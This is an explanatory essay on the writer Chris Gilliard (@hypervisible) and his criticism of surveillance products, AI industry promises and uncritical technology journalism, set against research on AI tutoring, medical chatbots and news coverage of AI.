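# Chris Gilliard (@hypervisible) on AI hype, technology journalism and the refusal of surveillance technology

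## Who is Chris Gilliard, and what does he do as @hypervisible?

Chris Gilliard is an American writer and speaker on digital privacy and surveillance who taught English for years at Macomb Community College, in the suburbs of Detroit. He posts as @hypervisible, at first on Twitter and now on Bluesky. He became known for criticising surveillance products such as doorbell cameras, fitness trackers and the software schools use to monitor students. More recently he has also criticised artificial intelligence and the promises companies make to sell it.

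Generative AI and facial recognition come up throughout Gilliard's work, and he regards both as threats to privacy. Generative AI systems, such as ChatGPT, produce text, images or other output after training on large amounts of data. Facial recognition software identifies or verifies a person by comparing an image of their face with stored images. When Anika Collier Navaroli asked him to define privacy in *Through to Thriving* (2025), he borrowed a definition from the surveillance scholar Sava Saheli Singh: the right and agency of a person or community to avoid scrutiny, within reason, of their body, data or property. Including communities matters because much of what he objects to happens to groups, such as the students of one college or the Black residents of one city.

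### From the classroom to Congress

Gilliard has a doctorate in rhetoric and composition from Purdue University, according to the local news site Deadline Detroit. He did much of the writing that made him known while working full time. In an interview at the University of Virginia's law school, he said he had taught ten courses a year. He had thought that was fairly normal, he said, and only noticed how much work it was once he stopped.

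Gilliard was a visiting research fellow at Harvard's Shorenstein Center, which studies media and politics, while still teaching at Macomb. He then joined the first cohort of Just Tech Fellows, which ran from 2022 to 2024. The Social Science Research Council, which funded the fellowship, describes his project in its profile *Chris Gilliard* as a taxonomy of new surveillance technologies. He planned to interview affected communities and sort the technologies by what information they collect, whom they collect it from and how their makers handle it. He is now co-director of the Critical Internet Studies Institute.

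Gilliard's book, *Luxury Surveillance*, is under contract with MIT Press. The title is his term for surveillance that people pay for and regard as a benefit, such as a fitness tracker. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) biography *Chris Gilliard* gave 2025 as the publication year, but Gilliard still called the book forthcoming when he spoke to Navaroli that November. No published edition had turned up by early December 2026.

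His best-known public appearance came earlier, on 21 November 2019, before a House of Representatives task force on financial technology. The staff memo for the hearing, the House Financial Services Committee's *Banking on Your Data* (2019), lists five witnesses, including a consumer advocate, a computer scientist and the head of an industry data-exchange body. In his *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* (2019), Gilliard told the task force that it could not usefully separate "financial" data from the rest, because data brokers collect so much about people that other details can stand in for a legally protected category such as race. He wanted companies to show that a product would not harm consumers before they sold it, much as food and drug safety rules require. He added that he wanted stronger regulation, not self-regulation by companies. He later went further and argued that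 some of these technologies should not exist at all.

### The filtered college and digital redlining

The idea he brought to Congress began when his students could not do their research on campus because the college filtered the internet.

The filter mattered especially because many of Gilliard's students had no internet at home or were juggling several jobs, so they could do their coursework only while they were at college. It was also crude. Gilliard told Navaroli that it blocked parts of the Bible, poems by June Jordan and E. E. Cummings, and an interview with Jimmy Carter that had run in *Playboy*, while anyone determined enough could still get to the material it was meant to block. He began campaigning for the college to reverse the policy, and taught himself how filtering works and who decides what to filter.

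Gilliard and Hugh Culik, another community-college professor, built an argument on the case in a 2016 article for teachers. They describe a student they call Nina, who wants to write about revenge porn, the posting of someone's intimate pictures without consent. She searches in a campus computer lab and finds only pages about *Revenge*, a television drama. She gets no notice that a filter has removed the rest, so she reasonably concludes that there is little to say on the subject and picks another. They recall that an older filter at least set off a buzzer at the librarian's desk when a student searched for a forbidden word. The newer kind doesn't alert the student but can keep a record of her attempt, and they write that "in this environment, curiosity looks a lot like transgression."

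They called this digital redlining, after the practice that shaped the city around them. In the 1930s the federal Home Owners' Loan Corporation drew colour-coded maps of large American cities to show where loans would be available, and the areas differed by race. In Detroit, redlining shut Black, Arab and Eastern European residents out of mortgages. Part of the Birwood Wall, a six-foot wall that builders put up to separate a white neighbourhood from a Black one, still stands. Gilliard grew up two miles from 8 Mile, a road where he remembers lenders and investors favouring one side and shunning the other. He came to think that good and bad access to information were distributed in much the same way.

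Gilliard and Culik insist that redlining is not a new name for the "digital divide", the more familiar term for unequal access. A divide is a result that may have many causes without anyone having chosen it, whereas redlining is something people do, as when an administrator writes a policy, a technician configures a filter, or a college buys the smaller package of academic journals. Most of their argument depends on this distinction, because it shifts the focus from what students lack to who made the choice and for whom.

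For evidence beyond their own campus, they began with about 30 community college acceptable-use policies, the rules a college sets for its network, and found that these consistently emphasized prohibited uses and limited privacy. They then interviewed information officers at several kinds of institution and widened the sample to 109 policies. The more research an institution did, the more its policies treated the network as a shared environment with many stakeholders. Colleges that focused on job training tended to treat it as a way to deliver whatever the school had decided to teach.

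This evidence is suggestive, but weaker than the name "redlining" implies. Gilliard and Culik give no counts for the 109 policies, and a policy's wording may not match what a filter blocks. They also compare types of college, which shows differences by class. For race, they rely on history and on what they knew of Detroit. A sceptic could add that the mapmakers of the 1930s sorted people by race on purpose, whereas a keyword filter blocks the same poem for every student. Gilliard and Culik answer that intention is only part of redlining, which happens when officials decide what is "good enough" for certain students and also when nobody considers the question. They accept that colleges need some filtering, for instance against malware and child abuse images.

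Later figures from schools support this, though the difference is not large. The Markup's *Schools Were Just Supposed to Block Porn* (2024) cites a Center for Democracy and Technology survey that asked teachers whether filtering and blocking can make assignments harder to complete. In high-poverty schools, 62 percent said yes, compared with 50 percent in schools with less poverty. The survey recorded teachers' opinions and did not cover colleges.

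When Navaroli credited Gilliard with coining the phrase, he replied that he was fairly sure Jathan Sadowski and Astra Taylor had used it in an article before his own appeared, and that he had helped to popularise it. He also applies it to much more than filters. In his testimony it covers the "creation and maintenance of technology practices" that deepen discrimination against already disadvantaged groups. His example was Facebook, whose advertising tools let advertisers keep Black people from seeing housing ads, as ProPublica reporters had found, even though the Fair Housing Act forbids it. This is much closer to the original redlining than a blocked poem is, because it involves housing and sorts people by race. According to the notes for Marx's podcast episode with Gilliard, *Digital Redlining in the Frictionless Society*, the federal housing department sued Facebook over such ads in 2019,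 and Amazon at first excluded predominantly Black neighbourhoods in Boston from same-day delivery.

In testimony before Congress, Gilliard paired the term with "predatory inclusion," a phrase from the sociologists Louise Seamster and Raphaël Charron-Chénier. It means offering people something they have long gone without, on terms that undo the benefit. Together, the two ideas describe how a group can be harmed both by being shut out and by being let in. His example was Earnin, a cash-advance app that asked users for a "tip" instead of interest. The suggested tip on a one-week advance of $100 was $9, which would come to 469 percent a year if the advance counted as a loan.

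### How the account works

Much of what Gilliard does as @hypervisible is reading. He told Navaroli that he takes a walk in the morning and then goes through his feeds in Feedly, a feed reader. He has Google alerts for a list of terms, checks the *Financial Times* daily and looks for reporting from outside the United States. He singles out independent outlets such as 404 Media and ProPublica. When something catches his eye, he posts it with a remark, often a dry one. Navaroli, a regular reader, described the result as news you might have missed, with commentary and context.

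Gilliard's remarks sometimes grow into something longer. His idea of "luxury surveillance" began as a remark comparing Apple Watches and Fitbits with ankle monitors, a comparison he thought too obvious to need defending. Another remark, "Every future imagined by a tech company is worse than a previous iteration," became a slogan. He has had it printed on T-shirts and says he makes no money from them. After Amazon bought the video doorbell maker Ring in 2018, he changed his Twitter display name to "One Ring (Doorbell) to Surveil Them All" and offered himself to reporters as a source on the subject.

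In January 2024, for example, Arizona State University announced a partnership with OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Gilliard posted the news on Bluesky, and several people replied that one early effect would be to get rid of teaching staff without tenure. In February he made the same argument, drawn from these replies, on the podcast episode *Universities Anxiously Buy in to the Hype* (Bender and Hanna, 2024). He applied it to his own field, saying that composition courses are often taught by part-time teachers with insecure jobs, and that those jobs could be the ones to go.

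Gilliard's short posts survive unevenly, often only as paraphrases or fragments in other people's articles, without the date or the item he was answering. A sardonic line makes little sense without that item, so his essays, testimony and recorded conversations are better sources for his views.

The account reached a wider public in September 2021, when Will Oremus profiled Gilliard in the *Washington Post*. The headline, as listed by the Benton Institute (2021), described him as a community-college professor fighting Silicon Valley's "surveillance machine" and added, "People are listening." Deadline Detroit noted that he had about 24,000 Twitter followers at the time, a modest number for the subject of a national profile. Oremus argued that Gilliard mattered because of who read him. In his account, ideas from academic research were reaching the public and technology workers through journalism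 and accounts like Gilliard's, and pressure from those groups had moved companies when Congress had not. That is plausible, but it does not show that any particular post led a company to change course.

The article almost did not run because Gilliard would not let the paper photograph his face. He keeps his face and personal details off the internet when he can, and he regards this as part of his work. He told Navaroli that if someone in his position can refuse to appear on camera, others may feel freer to refuse too.

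### Leaving Twitter

Gilliard says he testified before Congress because somebody knew his work from Twitter, and he credits the site for his commissions from *Wired* and *The Atlantic* and for an NBC appearance about video doorbells. He also found other scholars there, including Frank Pasquale and Safiya Noble, whose discussions drew him further into the field. Twitter employees contributed to some of this visibility. Navaroli recalled that, while working there around 2020, she helped get his account verified as part of an effort to verify people other than the white men who happened to know an employee, and Gilliard confirmed this.

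Gilliard left Twitter in late October 2022, as Elon Musk took over the company. He expected the site to become a tool for amplifying right-wing narratives and felt he could not in good conscience stay. That December, *Wired* published his conversation about the move with Kishonna Gray, a scholar of digital media. An extract in the Berkman Klein Center's *For Black Folks, Digital Migration Is Nothing New* (2022) argues that Twitter had only passed from one "mercurial billionaire" to another, and that its users had been wrong to think of it as theirs or as a public square.

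Gilliard agrees that he lost an audience by leaving Twitter, which is the usual objection to leaving. He says Bluesky does not have Twitter's reach "at all". But he thinks people who urge others to stay misunderstand how the site has changed. Twitter once had a disproportionate influence on what the media talked about, and a left-leaning critic could become known there for a good line. In his view, the new owners changed the site so that this seldom happens now, and staying would not have reversed that. He gives no figures for any of this. Others still passed on what he posted, however. More than a year after he left, the linguist Emily Bender told listeners to the podcast she hosts with the sociologist Alex Hanna that the show covered many of its items because Gilliard had brought them up on social media.

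## What does he say is wrong with the way AI and surveillance products are sold?

Gilliard usually complains that a new product will not work, and that it would do harm if it did. He made both complaints when Arthur Holland Michel interviewed him for the Carnegie Council's *Surveillance Tech's Infinite Loop of Harms, with Chris Gilliard* (April 2022). He said that much of the news he wakes up to is "just a gigantic hype cycle", in which companies spend heavily to convince governments, schools and everyone else that a technology is both possible and desirable, when often it is neither. One of his examples was apps marketed as able to diagnose mental illness from facial movements or voice. He sided with those who think such apps will never work, but he expected advertisers and police to use the diagnoses anyway, often without the person's knowledge.

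In the same interview he said he asks whether a new technology is possible, whether people want what it does if it works, and whom it harms in the ideal case, "whether the thing is accurate or not". A product can do well on one question and badly on another. Apple's AirTag, a small tracker for finding lost keys, works as Apple promised, which also makes it attractive to stalkers.

### Altman's promise and Gilliard's reply

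A few months after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tweeted that such tools would make people more productive, healthier ("AI medical advisors for people who can't afford care"), smarter (students learning with ChatGPT) and more entertained. Gilliard (2023), in *Challenging Tech's Imagined Future*, read the tweet as Altman's plan for other people's lives.

Gilliard draws on Ruha Benjamin, a scholar of race and technology, who argues that people fight over imagination and that most have to live inside someone else's. What the powerful imagine as efficiency or profit can be a nightmare for the people subjected to it. Gilliard wrote that ChatGPT has no imagination of its own: "It doesn't know, think, feel, or imagine." The future it is supposed to bring is imagined by the people who build and promote it. In that future, he wrote, a "bullshit engine" tutors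 low-income students, and a chatbot that often makes mistakes treats people who cannot afford a doctor.

An obvious objection is that he has picked the wrong comparison. Someone who cannot afford care isn't choosing between a chatbot and a doctor, and a flawed adviser may well be better than none. Gilliard doesn't address this in the essay, but he had touched on it the year before, when he told Holland Michel that the article about diagnostic apps opened by saying people needed better access to therapy and then offered them software. He seems to worry that the cheap substitute will replace the care people needed. He gives no evidence for this political prediction, though it is not far-fetched.

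Altman had also tweeted that ChatGPT should favour no politics by default but should take a side if a user wanted it to. Gilliard took this to mean that fascists and racists could adjust the chatbot to their politics as easily as anyone else. He compared it with Mark Zuckerberg's talk of "community", which sounded good until Facebook helped white supremacists find one another. Citing the political theorist Langdon Winner, he added that technology has politics of its own and that companies that deny this are not being neutral. He is right to worry about adjustment without limits, and Altman's tweet mentioned no limits. But if the chatbot doesn't adjust to its users, OpenAI has to choose one set of politics for all of them. Gilliard, who hardly trusts technology companies with that sort of power, does not say who should choose instead.

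The essay also contains Gilliard's clearest comment on existential risk, the idea that advanced AI could threaten humanity as a whole. OpenAI says it aims partly to prevent "misuse, drastic accidents, and societal disruption" from artificial general intelligence. Gilliard replied that Altman's tweets seemed to promise "exactly that kind of dystopia for poor, disabled, and marginalized people." He is commenting on who gets hurt by the products on sale, and does not go on to discuss whether the larger danger is real.

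### The watch and the ankle monitor

Gilliard had already found a way to talk about products that suit some people and burden others. In 2021 he and David Golumbia, who taught English at Virginia Commonwealth University, turned his remark about fitness trackers into an essay for Real Life, *Luxury Surveillance*. It opens with a GPS tracker worn on an arm or a leg. People will pay hundreds of dollars to wear a sleek one called an Apple Watch, while courts and immigration officials make others wear a bulky one as a condition of release, and often charge them for it.

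Gilliard and Golumbia call the watch luxury surveillance and the ankle monitor imposed surveillance, which the wearer would refuse if he could. The watch can collect more data about its wearer than the monitor does, including heart readings that a parole officer might need a warrant to get. They conclude that people who wear fitness trackers are "putting themselves on parole and paying for the privilege."

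That goes too far, because a person can take off an Apple Watch without being sent back to prison. Consent matters, and so does what the people holding the data can do to the wearer. Gilliard and Golumbia are more convincing when they show how easily one kind of surveillance turns into the other. Employee wellness programmes offer bonuses to staff who hand over health data, which in practice can penalise everyone who declines. A company called Shadowtrack sells corrections departments a wristwatch with GPS and heart-rate sensors that sounds much like a consumer smartwatch. They argue more broadly that people who buy surveillance products make surveillance seem normal, and so easier to impose on people who have no choice.

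The video doorbell is a better example of harm to other people, since it mostly records passers-by. In his UVA Law interview, Gilliard described a friend in Beverly Hills who bought a Ring doorbell against his advice and was soon sending him clips of strangers, asking whether to call the police. The doorbell had made him anxious, and the anxiety made him check it more. Gilliard added that Amazon used to bear the cost of parcels stolen from doorsteps, and that the doorbell began as a way to cut those losses. He and Golumbia had written that data showed Ring owners were no safer than before, though they gave no figures. In the interview he said only that no empirical evidence showed that the doorbells keep people safe, which is easier to defend.

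He wrote about the buyers for a tactical reason. When he told people that surveillance harmed Black people, trans people or women seeking abortions, they often answered that they still needed their packages. So he set out to persuade them that it would harm them too. IAPP's *Op-ed* (2022) quotes a passage from *The Atlantic* in which he told buyers that employers, stalkers and abusive partners already used these devices against people. He wrote that "to buy into these ecosystems is to tacitly support their associated harms."

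### When surveillance becomes the benefit

By November 2025 Gilliard thought the sales pitch had changed. He told Navaroli that companies such as Facebook used to offer a free service in return for "a little bit" of surveillance. In his view that was always a lie, because the surveillance was never little. Data brokers keep lists as specific as parents whose child has just died of cancer. Now, he said, the makers of AI devices promise that "the surveillance is the benefit." They claim a device will help people improve their lives if they let it watch them sleep, listen to them talk to their partner and record them on the way to work.

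The change is less sudden than he makes it sound, because his definition of luxury surveillance four years earlier already covered products that people buy for the tracking. In *Amazon and the Rise of 'Luxury Surveillance'*, Gilliard (2022) imagined a customer waking to a bedside device that had monitored her movements all night, with neighbourhood camera footage waiting on her phone.

Gilliard pointed out that police body cameras have produced untold hours of footage that nobody has watched, because no department will pay people to do it. Until now that has protected almost everyone on the tapes. If AI software can search all of it cheaply, old recordings that interested no one become a record of who was where and with whom. Gilliard called this a promise and said he did not know whether AI could fulfill it. He similarly said that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a person's behalf,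 would need access to an unprecedented amount of that person's life if they worked.

Smart glasses are the current product Gilliard likes least, and he wants people to reject them. The Nation's *Smart Glasses Are Ushering In an Antisocial World* (2025) introduces a conversation in which he discussed how technology executives sell them as both stylish and indispensable at work. The two pitches reach different people. *Meta x Kylie glasses are not a cute creator's accessory* (Rashid and Hard Reset, 2026) describes a Meta advertisement in which the celebrity Kylie Jenner wears a pair while she sorts fan mail and directs her staff. Amazon is developing glasses for its workers, and Axon sells body cameras for shop and hospital staff. Gilliard expects most of these workers won't be able to refuse the devices.

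Some of his concern about glasses has proved justified. Prosecutors in France are investigating videos of women whom wearers filmed without their knowledge, according to CIVICUS Lens' *PRIVACY RIGHTS* (2026), and a German organisation has filed a complaint against Meta, which has about 76 percent of the world market. In *The connected gaze*, an interview study for the European Data Protection Board, the sociologist Yann Bruna (2026) found that people used the glasses to collect evidence against one another. He also found a power gap between those who watch and those who are watched, but noted that the same people increasingly do both. That complicates a division into buyers and victims, but is consistent with Gilliard's warning that the harm spreads to everyone.

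The public has reacted inconsistently to these products. In *Why the New Surveillance Doesn't Feel Like Surveillance at All*, Cotton (2026) observed that Americans were cutting down and shooting at licence-plate cameras in the same month that millions of them were telling chatbots things they would not tell a close friend. A friendly conversation does not look like surveillance the way a camera on a pole does.

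### Selling safety to schools

Schools buy surveillance under intense pressure. In May 2022 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at an elementary school in Uvalde, Texas, and schools across the state promised new security measures. Gizmodo's *Surveillance Tech Didn't Stop the Uvalde Massacre* reported that Uvalde's school district had already installed state-of-the-art surveillance in line with the governor's recommendations.

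That July, Gilliard argued in *Wired* that surveillance would not protect children from shootings. He expanded on this in a podcast episode with Marx, *Surveillance Won't Protect Students w/ Chris Gilliard*, arguing that the products make life worse for students and do nothing about the problem they are supposed to solve. This is his clearest example of an oversold product, because the seller's promise is specific and hard to check. The ACLU's report *Digital Dystopia* describes companies flooding school officials with marketing that presented their products as highly effective.

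One massacre in a well-equipped district doesn't show that surveillance never works, since a prevented shooting may leave little trace. But the company selling the equipment should provide evidence that it works, and schools have bought it without that evidence. Beverly Hills High School's system, which includes facial recognition, drones and listening devices in the bathrooms, cost the district $4.8 million in the 2024–25 financial year, according to Slashdot's *Welcome To America's New Surveillance High Schools*. Education Week (2026) reported in May on a startup whose co-founder hopes its drones for confronting gunmen will become as common in schools as sprinklers, although nobody had yet used one in a real school shooting.

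Who is harmed is a harder question here than Gilliard's summary suggests. Brookings warns that school surveillance can draw students of colour into a cycle of monitoring and contact with police. It also cites a survey in which only 37 percent of Black secondary students agreed that they were safe from violence at school, against 53 percent of white students. The students most at risk from the cameras also have the most reason to want protection, so telling them that a product is useless does not address their worries about safety.

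### Do the products work now?

Gilliard makes three claims against these products: they don't work, they do harm even when they work, and they benefit some people while harming others. The first claim has held up least well. In 2023 he described ChatGPT as "not ready for prime time", and Altman admitted at the time that it might make up facts. But tutoring was one of the uses Gilliard mocked, and AI tutors have since become good.

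*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested 2,383 people on questions like those in the GRE, an entrance exam for American graduate schools. Each person took a test before and after spending an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or some unrelated videos. People with AI tutors improved by about six percentage points more than those who watched videos. Their gains were within one point of those of people with expert human tutors, which counted as equivalent under the study's rules. The cheapest AI tutor also matched the human tutors, and cost about seven cents a session, compared with a going rate of $75 an hour for a human tutor.

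This result counts against the phrase "bullshit engine" and weakens the charge that poor students would get an inferior substitute, but it does not settle the matter. The equivalence did not hold for the verbal questions alone, the participants were mostly students aged 18 to 23, and they took the second test straight after the lesson. A low-income child who spends a year with a chatbot instead of a teacher is in a different position. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, reviewed 88 studies and concluded that AI tutors can improve learning, but found little evidence on whether students remember what they learned or can apply it elsewhere.

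The design of an AI tutor also matters. In *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), explanations tailored to each student's mistakes had no detectable advantage over generic ones. Students learned more when an AI tutor responded to each error with questions that led them to the right answer, but they also spent nearly twice as long practising.

The record in medicine is more mixed. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had 802 American adults use one of Google's chatbots to prepare for a doctor's appointment, and the advice was safe and useful. But Altman promised advisers for people who can't afford the appointment, and they need to know whether to seek care at all. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6 percent of clear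 emergencies and recommended too much care in 64.8 percent of cases that people could have handled at home. The study used written cases rather than patients. Still, underestimating an emergency is most dangerous for someone who has no doctor to correct the mistake, so Gilliard's objection to this promise still has force.

Gilliard's claim about harm holds even if AI works well. If anything, it gets stronger as the technology improves, because unwatched footage stays harmless only while software is too poor or too expensive to search it. He has never quite reconciled this with his scepticism, since a reader who agrees that AI is mostly hype has less reason to fear what it will do with the recordings.

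The claim about who benefits holds in a narrower form. Seven-cent tutoring could most help students who could never have paid for a human tutor, and a critic who cares about them has to count that benefit. Gilliard is still persuasive about choice. A shopper can decline to buy smart glasses, but a warehouse worker may have to wear them, and a student whose school replaces a teacher with a chatbot can't choose the teacher instead.

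### Is "hype" the right complaint?

Some critics who share most of Gilliard's politics think it is a mistake to talk about hype at all. In their 2025 essay *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us*, Hagen Blix and Glimmer argue that people who call AI hype are making a technical claim, that it can't do what the seller says. They write that hardly any problem would be solved if the hype vanished. They give the example of the US State Department, which uses AI to scan social media and cancel visas. Such a system will flag the wrong people, but those errors help a government that wants to frighten foreigners into silence, because nobody can be sure of being safe. A boss can likewise hold down workers' pay by threatening to replace them with AI, even if the AI is mediocre.

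Most of this criticism doesn't apply to Gilliard. He told Holland Michel that these technologies are mostly instruments of power, and his questions about harm apply whether or not a product is accurate. Blix and Glimmer even expect the same outcome he does, with cheap AI versions of tutors and therapists that are good enough to undercut the people who do the work. Their criticism does apply to his jokes about bullshit engines, because someone can reply that the next version will be better. But it also applies to their own claim that AI is by design incapable of telling truth from bullshit. That is another technical claim, and the tutoring results show that people may learn little from such a claim about whether a product is useful.

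The opposite complaint is that critics believe the sellers too much. Vinsel (2021) coined the word "criti-hype" for this in *You're Doing It Wrong*. Umbau's *Don't Believe the (Criti)-hype* describes it as criticism that relies on a company's boasts and exaggerates them, and applies the term to coverage of a 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. A company can profit from a warning that its product is dangerously powerful, because investors like powerful products. Vinsel's examples included Shoshana Zuboff, whose account of "surveillance capitalism" he thought took marketing claims at face value.

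This is awkward for Gilliard, because he and Golumbia cite Zuboff with approval. They write that the real money in fitness trackers comes from predicting and controlling behaviour, but they offer no evidence that the data gives anyone much control. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* repeats the writer Cory Doctorow's name for this sort of claim, the "mind-control ray" that Zuckerberg keeps selling to investors. Gilliard's case is stronger for harms that don't depend on controlling behaviour, such as a stalker tracking someone with an AirTag or a neighbour phoning in a report about someone seen on a doorbell camera.

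But a warning can suit a company's marketing and still be true. *Umbau* called it nonsense that AI was becoming competitive with humans at general tasks, and three years later cheap models were teaching exam preparation about as well as expert tutors. Anyone who dismisses a danger as criti-hype is predicting what the technology can do, and has to recheck that prediction as the technology changes. The same applies to Gilliard when he dismisses a promise.

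## What does he fault in technology journalism?

Gilliard faults reporters for repeating companies' promises unchecked. Most people first hear about new products in the news, so this kind of reporting spreads the promises further. He criticised it in detail in February 2024 on Bender and Hanna's podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. They went through two articles, one about Arizona State University's deal with OpenAI and one about a pair of "AI students" at Ferris State University in Michigan. Gilliard kept returning to the questions of whom the reporter had quoted, whether the article described the software as acting by itself, whether it mentioned surveillance and consent at all, and who stood to gain.

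### The Arizona State announcement

Lauren Coffey covered the deal for Inside Higher Ed, a news site about universities. Hanna said the article looked like marketing copy and was nearly identical to the university's press release.

She was right about the quotations. Arizona State University's press release, *A new collaboration with OpenAI charts the future of AI* (2024), contains statements from three executives: the university's president, its chief information officer and OpenAI's chief operating officer. Inside Higher Ed used one statement from each, changing only a preposition, and quoted nobody else. But Coffey also reported that the price was undisclosed, that the university wanted AI avatars to act as "study buddies", and that it planned an AI tutor for science and technology subjects. None of this is in the press release. Gilliard's first objection on the podcast was to the avatars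 and the tutor, so it relied on Coffey's reporting.

Gilliard noticed that the article included no instructors, although the university was about to ask its teachers to think up uses for ChatGPT. Many of them, he said, would "brainstorm their way into their own firing." Hanna added that there were no students either. Because the article drew on a narrow range of sources, the chief information officer's statement that "research shows" nearly two-thirds of organisations are exploring AI went unchallenged. Hanna pointed out that this research is about how many organisations are interested in AI and has no bearing on whether students learn anything.

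Gilliard also wondered who was paying the undisclosed sum, since OpenAI might just as easily be paying the university for the publicity. He was guessing, but a reporter could have asked which of them was paying.

Coffey left out the press release's promise of "enterprise-grade security measures" for users' data. Gilliard thought the promise was short on details, given how much students reveal about their lives and beliefs in class. Sanchez (2024) had already reported some of those details in *A new partnership paves the way for greater use of AI*, writing for the nonprofit Hechinger Report that OpenAI would not train its models on the university's data. She also reported that at first only faculty, staff and researchers who submitted proposals would get accounts, whereas Coffey had written that the deal would give students access.

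Even a reporter with no time for any of this can tell readers where the information came from. Axios disclosed that its article *OpenAI launches first university partnership with Arizona State* (2024) relied on the same press release. Coffey identified the executives' quotations as statements but did not mention that the university had published them together in a release.

What happened after the announcement matters more, but reporters seldom go back to find out. Marisa Porto, who teaches journalism at the University of North Carolina, makes this complaint about AI coverage generally in Straight Arrow News' *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*. She wants reporters to follow up on whether a product worked and whether people adopted it. In *OpenAI’s First College Partnership Sheds Light on How GPT Is Used*, Tremayne-Pengelly (2024) reported that the Arizona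 State deal had led to about 250 projects after seven months. That number came from OpenAI and doesn't measure what anyone learned.

### Ann and Fry

The second article was *Your classmate could be an AI student at this Michigan university*, by Melissa Frick (2024) of MLive, a Michigan news site. Frick reported that Ferris State had developed two AI students, Ann and Fry, who would enrol as freshmen. They would pick their own classes and a major, and eventually earn a degree "if they choose to do so."

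Gilliard said his one wish for such stories was that people "wouldn't just be stenographers in terms of reproducing some of this language." The software had not enrolled itself or chosen anything, but readers new to the subject might think it had "combed through the course catalog".

Frick attributed most of these claims to Kasey Thompson, the associate professor who was helping to lead the project. That partly excuses Frick, but she quoted only people who worked at Ferris State, so readers had no way to judge whether Thompson was right. She also reported that Ann and Fry had been given backstories to help them with tasks such as declaring a major, but didn't point out that this makes it hard to believe the choice would be theirs. *AI students take flight*, in the student newspaper Ferris State Torch, explained more plainly that students and faculty operated the two. Its reporter also found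 a student who was fascinated but had ethical concerns, and a provost who hoped the university's AI programme would attract recruits.

Researchers planned to put microphones in classrooms so that Ann and Fry could hear lectures and discussions. Frick reported this without asking whether the other students could object. Gilliard said he could not overstate how unsafe the plan was, and that the project's partners included the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and Homeland Security. He misread the article on this last point, since Frick had linked those agencies only to the development of the university's AI degree programme. He was still right to worry about where the recordings would go.

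He doubted that asking students for permission would solve the problem. He thought they couldn't give informed consent, because the people using these systems on them often don't know what will happen to the data later. This is too strict as a general rule, since a university can promise to delete its recordings by a certain date and students can agree to that. But it would still be useful for reporters to ask what will happen to the data.

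The best counterexample is Inside Higher Ed's own story on Ferris State, although the same publication had followed Arizona State's press release so closely. The story quoted academics from three other universities. Stephanie Fiore of Temple University wondered whether she would join a class discussion if she knew that someone was gathering data from it. Stephen Aguilar of the University of Southern California advised anyone who wanted to understand students to talk to them, much as Gilliard did on the podcast. The company helping to build Ann and Fry promised that students would never be exposed to anything they had not consented to. The reporter also explained the names that had puzzled Hanna: Ann is named after a librarian who has worked at Ferris State for more than 50 years, and Fry refers to Thompson's time at McDonald's head office.

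So a publication can run a rewritten press release and a properly reported story in the same month, and calling journalists "stenographers" may put too much blame on individuals. Porto blames the pace of announcements and the lack of money to pay for slower work. *AI Hype in Journalism*, the introduction to a special issue of the journal *Digital Journalism*, similarly treats hype as built into the norms of journalism and the rhetoric of the technology industry.

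Gilliard depends on reporters and praises outlets including 404 Media and ProPublica. He values reporters who test what a company does instead of relying on its answers. For the ProPublica investigation he cited to Congress, reporters didn't ask Facebook whether it discriminated, but bought housing ads to see whom the company would let them exclude.

### How typical are the two articles?

Bender and Hanna introduce their podcast by promising to find the worst AI hype they can. Articles chosen that way can show what bad reporting looks like, but not how common it is.

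Larger studies don't support the idea that the American press simply promotes AI. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used two language models to classify 8,924 articles about AI from newspapers in North America, China, India and the Middle East, published between January 2022 and September 2024. They estimated that a North American article had a 33.1 percent chance of being negative, compared with 12.8 to 14.7 percent in the other regions. North American articles were also about 15 percentage points more likely to draw a cautionary lesson, or five points after adjusting for their more negative tone. The American and Canadian papers were still less negative about AI than about other subjects, as their articles that were not mainly about AI had a 40.8 percent chance of being negative.

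However, a story can be negative without being sceptical. Frick could have warned that Ann and Fry would put professors out of work and still have taken Thompson's word for what they could do. Gilliard's complaint is more about whom reporters rely on than about how negative their stories are.

Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) studied this directly in *Disappointment or hype?*, having graduate students code 208 articles published in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* in the year to June 2022. The tone was mostly cautious, and reporters wrote more about present uses than about distant futures. But articles were more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were its developers or sellers. This is good evidence for Gilliard's point about sources, although the intended tone could also determine the choice of sources, since a reporter planning a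 friendly story may call only the company. The articles also predate ChatGPT.

In *Ask Me Anything*, Bareis (2026) read 86 *New York Times* articles published between ChatGPT's release and August 2024. He found that the newspaper gave chief executives a prominent platform and presented the companies' rivalry as a battle. Yet Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, told the *Times* in an interview that he was sometimes concerned when people used the word "race", so the newspaper was not simply repeating his words when it described a battle. Bareis picked the articles by hand and interpreted them closely, so his study can't show how often the *Times* wrote this way.

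Drawing on recent studies of coverage in several countries, Lewis, Zamith and Bunquin (2025) argue in *Technological Hype and AI in Journalism* that journalists keep hype going less by praising AI than by failing to examine it critically or find new sources. In China, for example, reporters writing about ChatGPT repeatedly turned to technology companies and their executives as sources. One of the studies they cite, summarised in the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, found that newspapers in the United States, Brazil and the Netherlands presented AI as inevitable. Inside Higher Ed printed a similar claim from Arizona State's president, who declared that AI systems "are here to stay".

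Media attention has stayed on a few people. Carma's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, a media-monitoring study of 12,000 articles from 2025, found that Sam Altman received 33 percent of the coverage of AI leaders and Elon Musk 27 percent. Some of that coverage was no doubt hostile, but even a hostile profile of Altman leaves less room for an instructor in Arizona.

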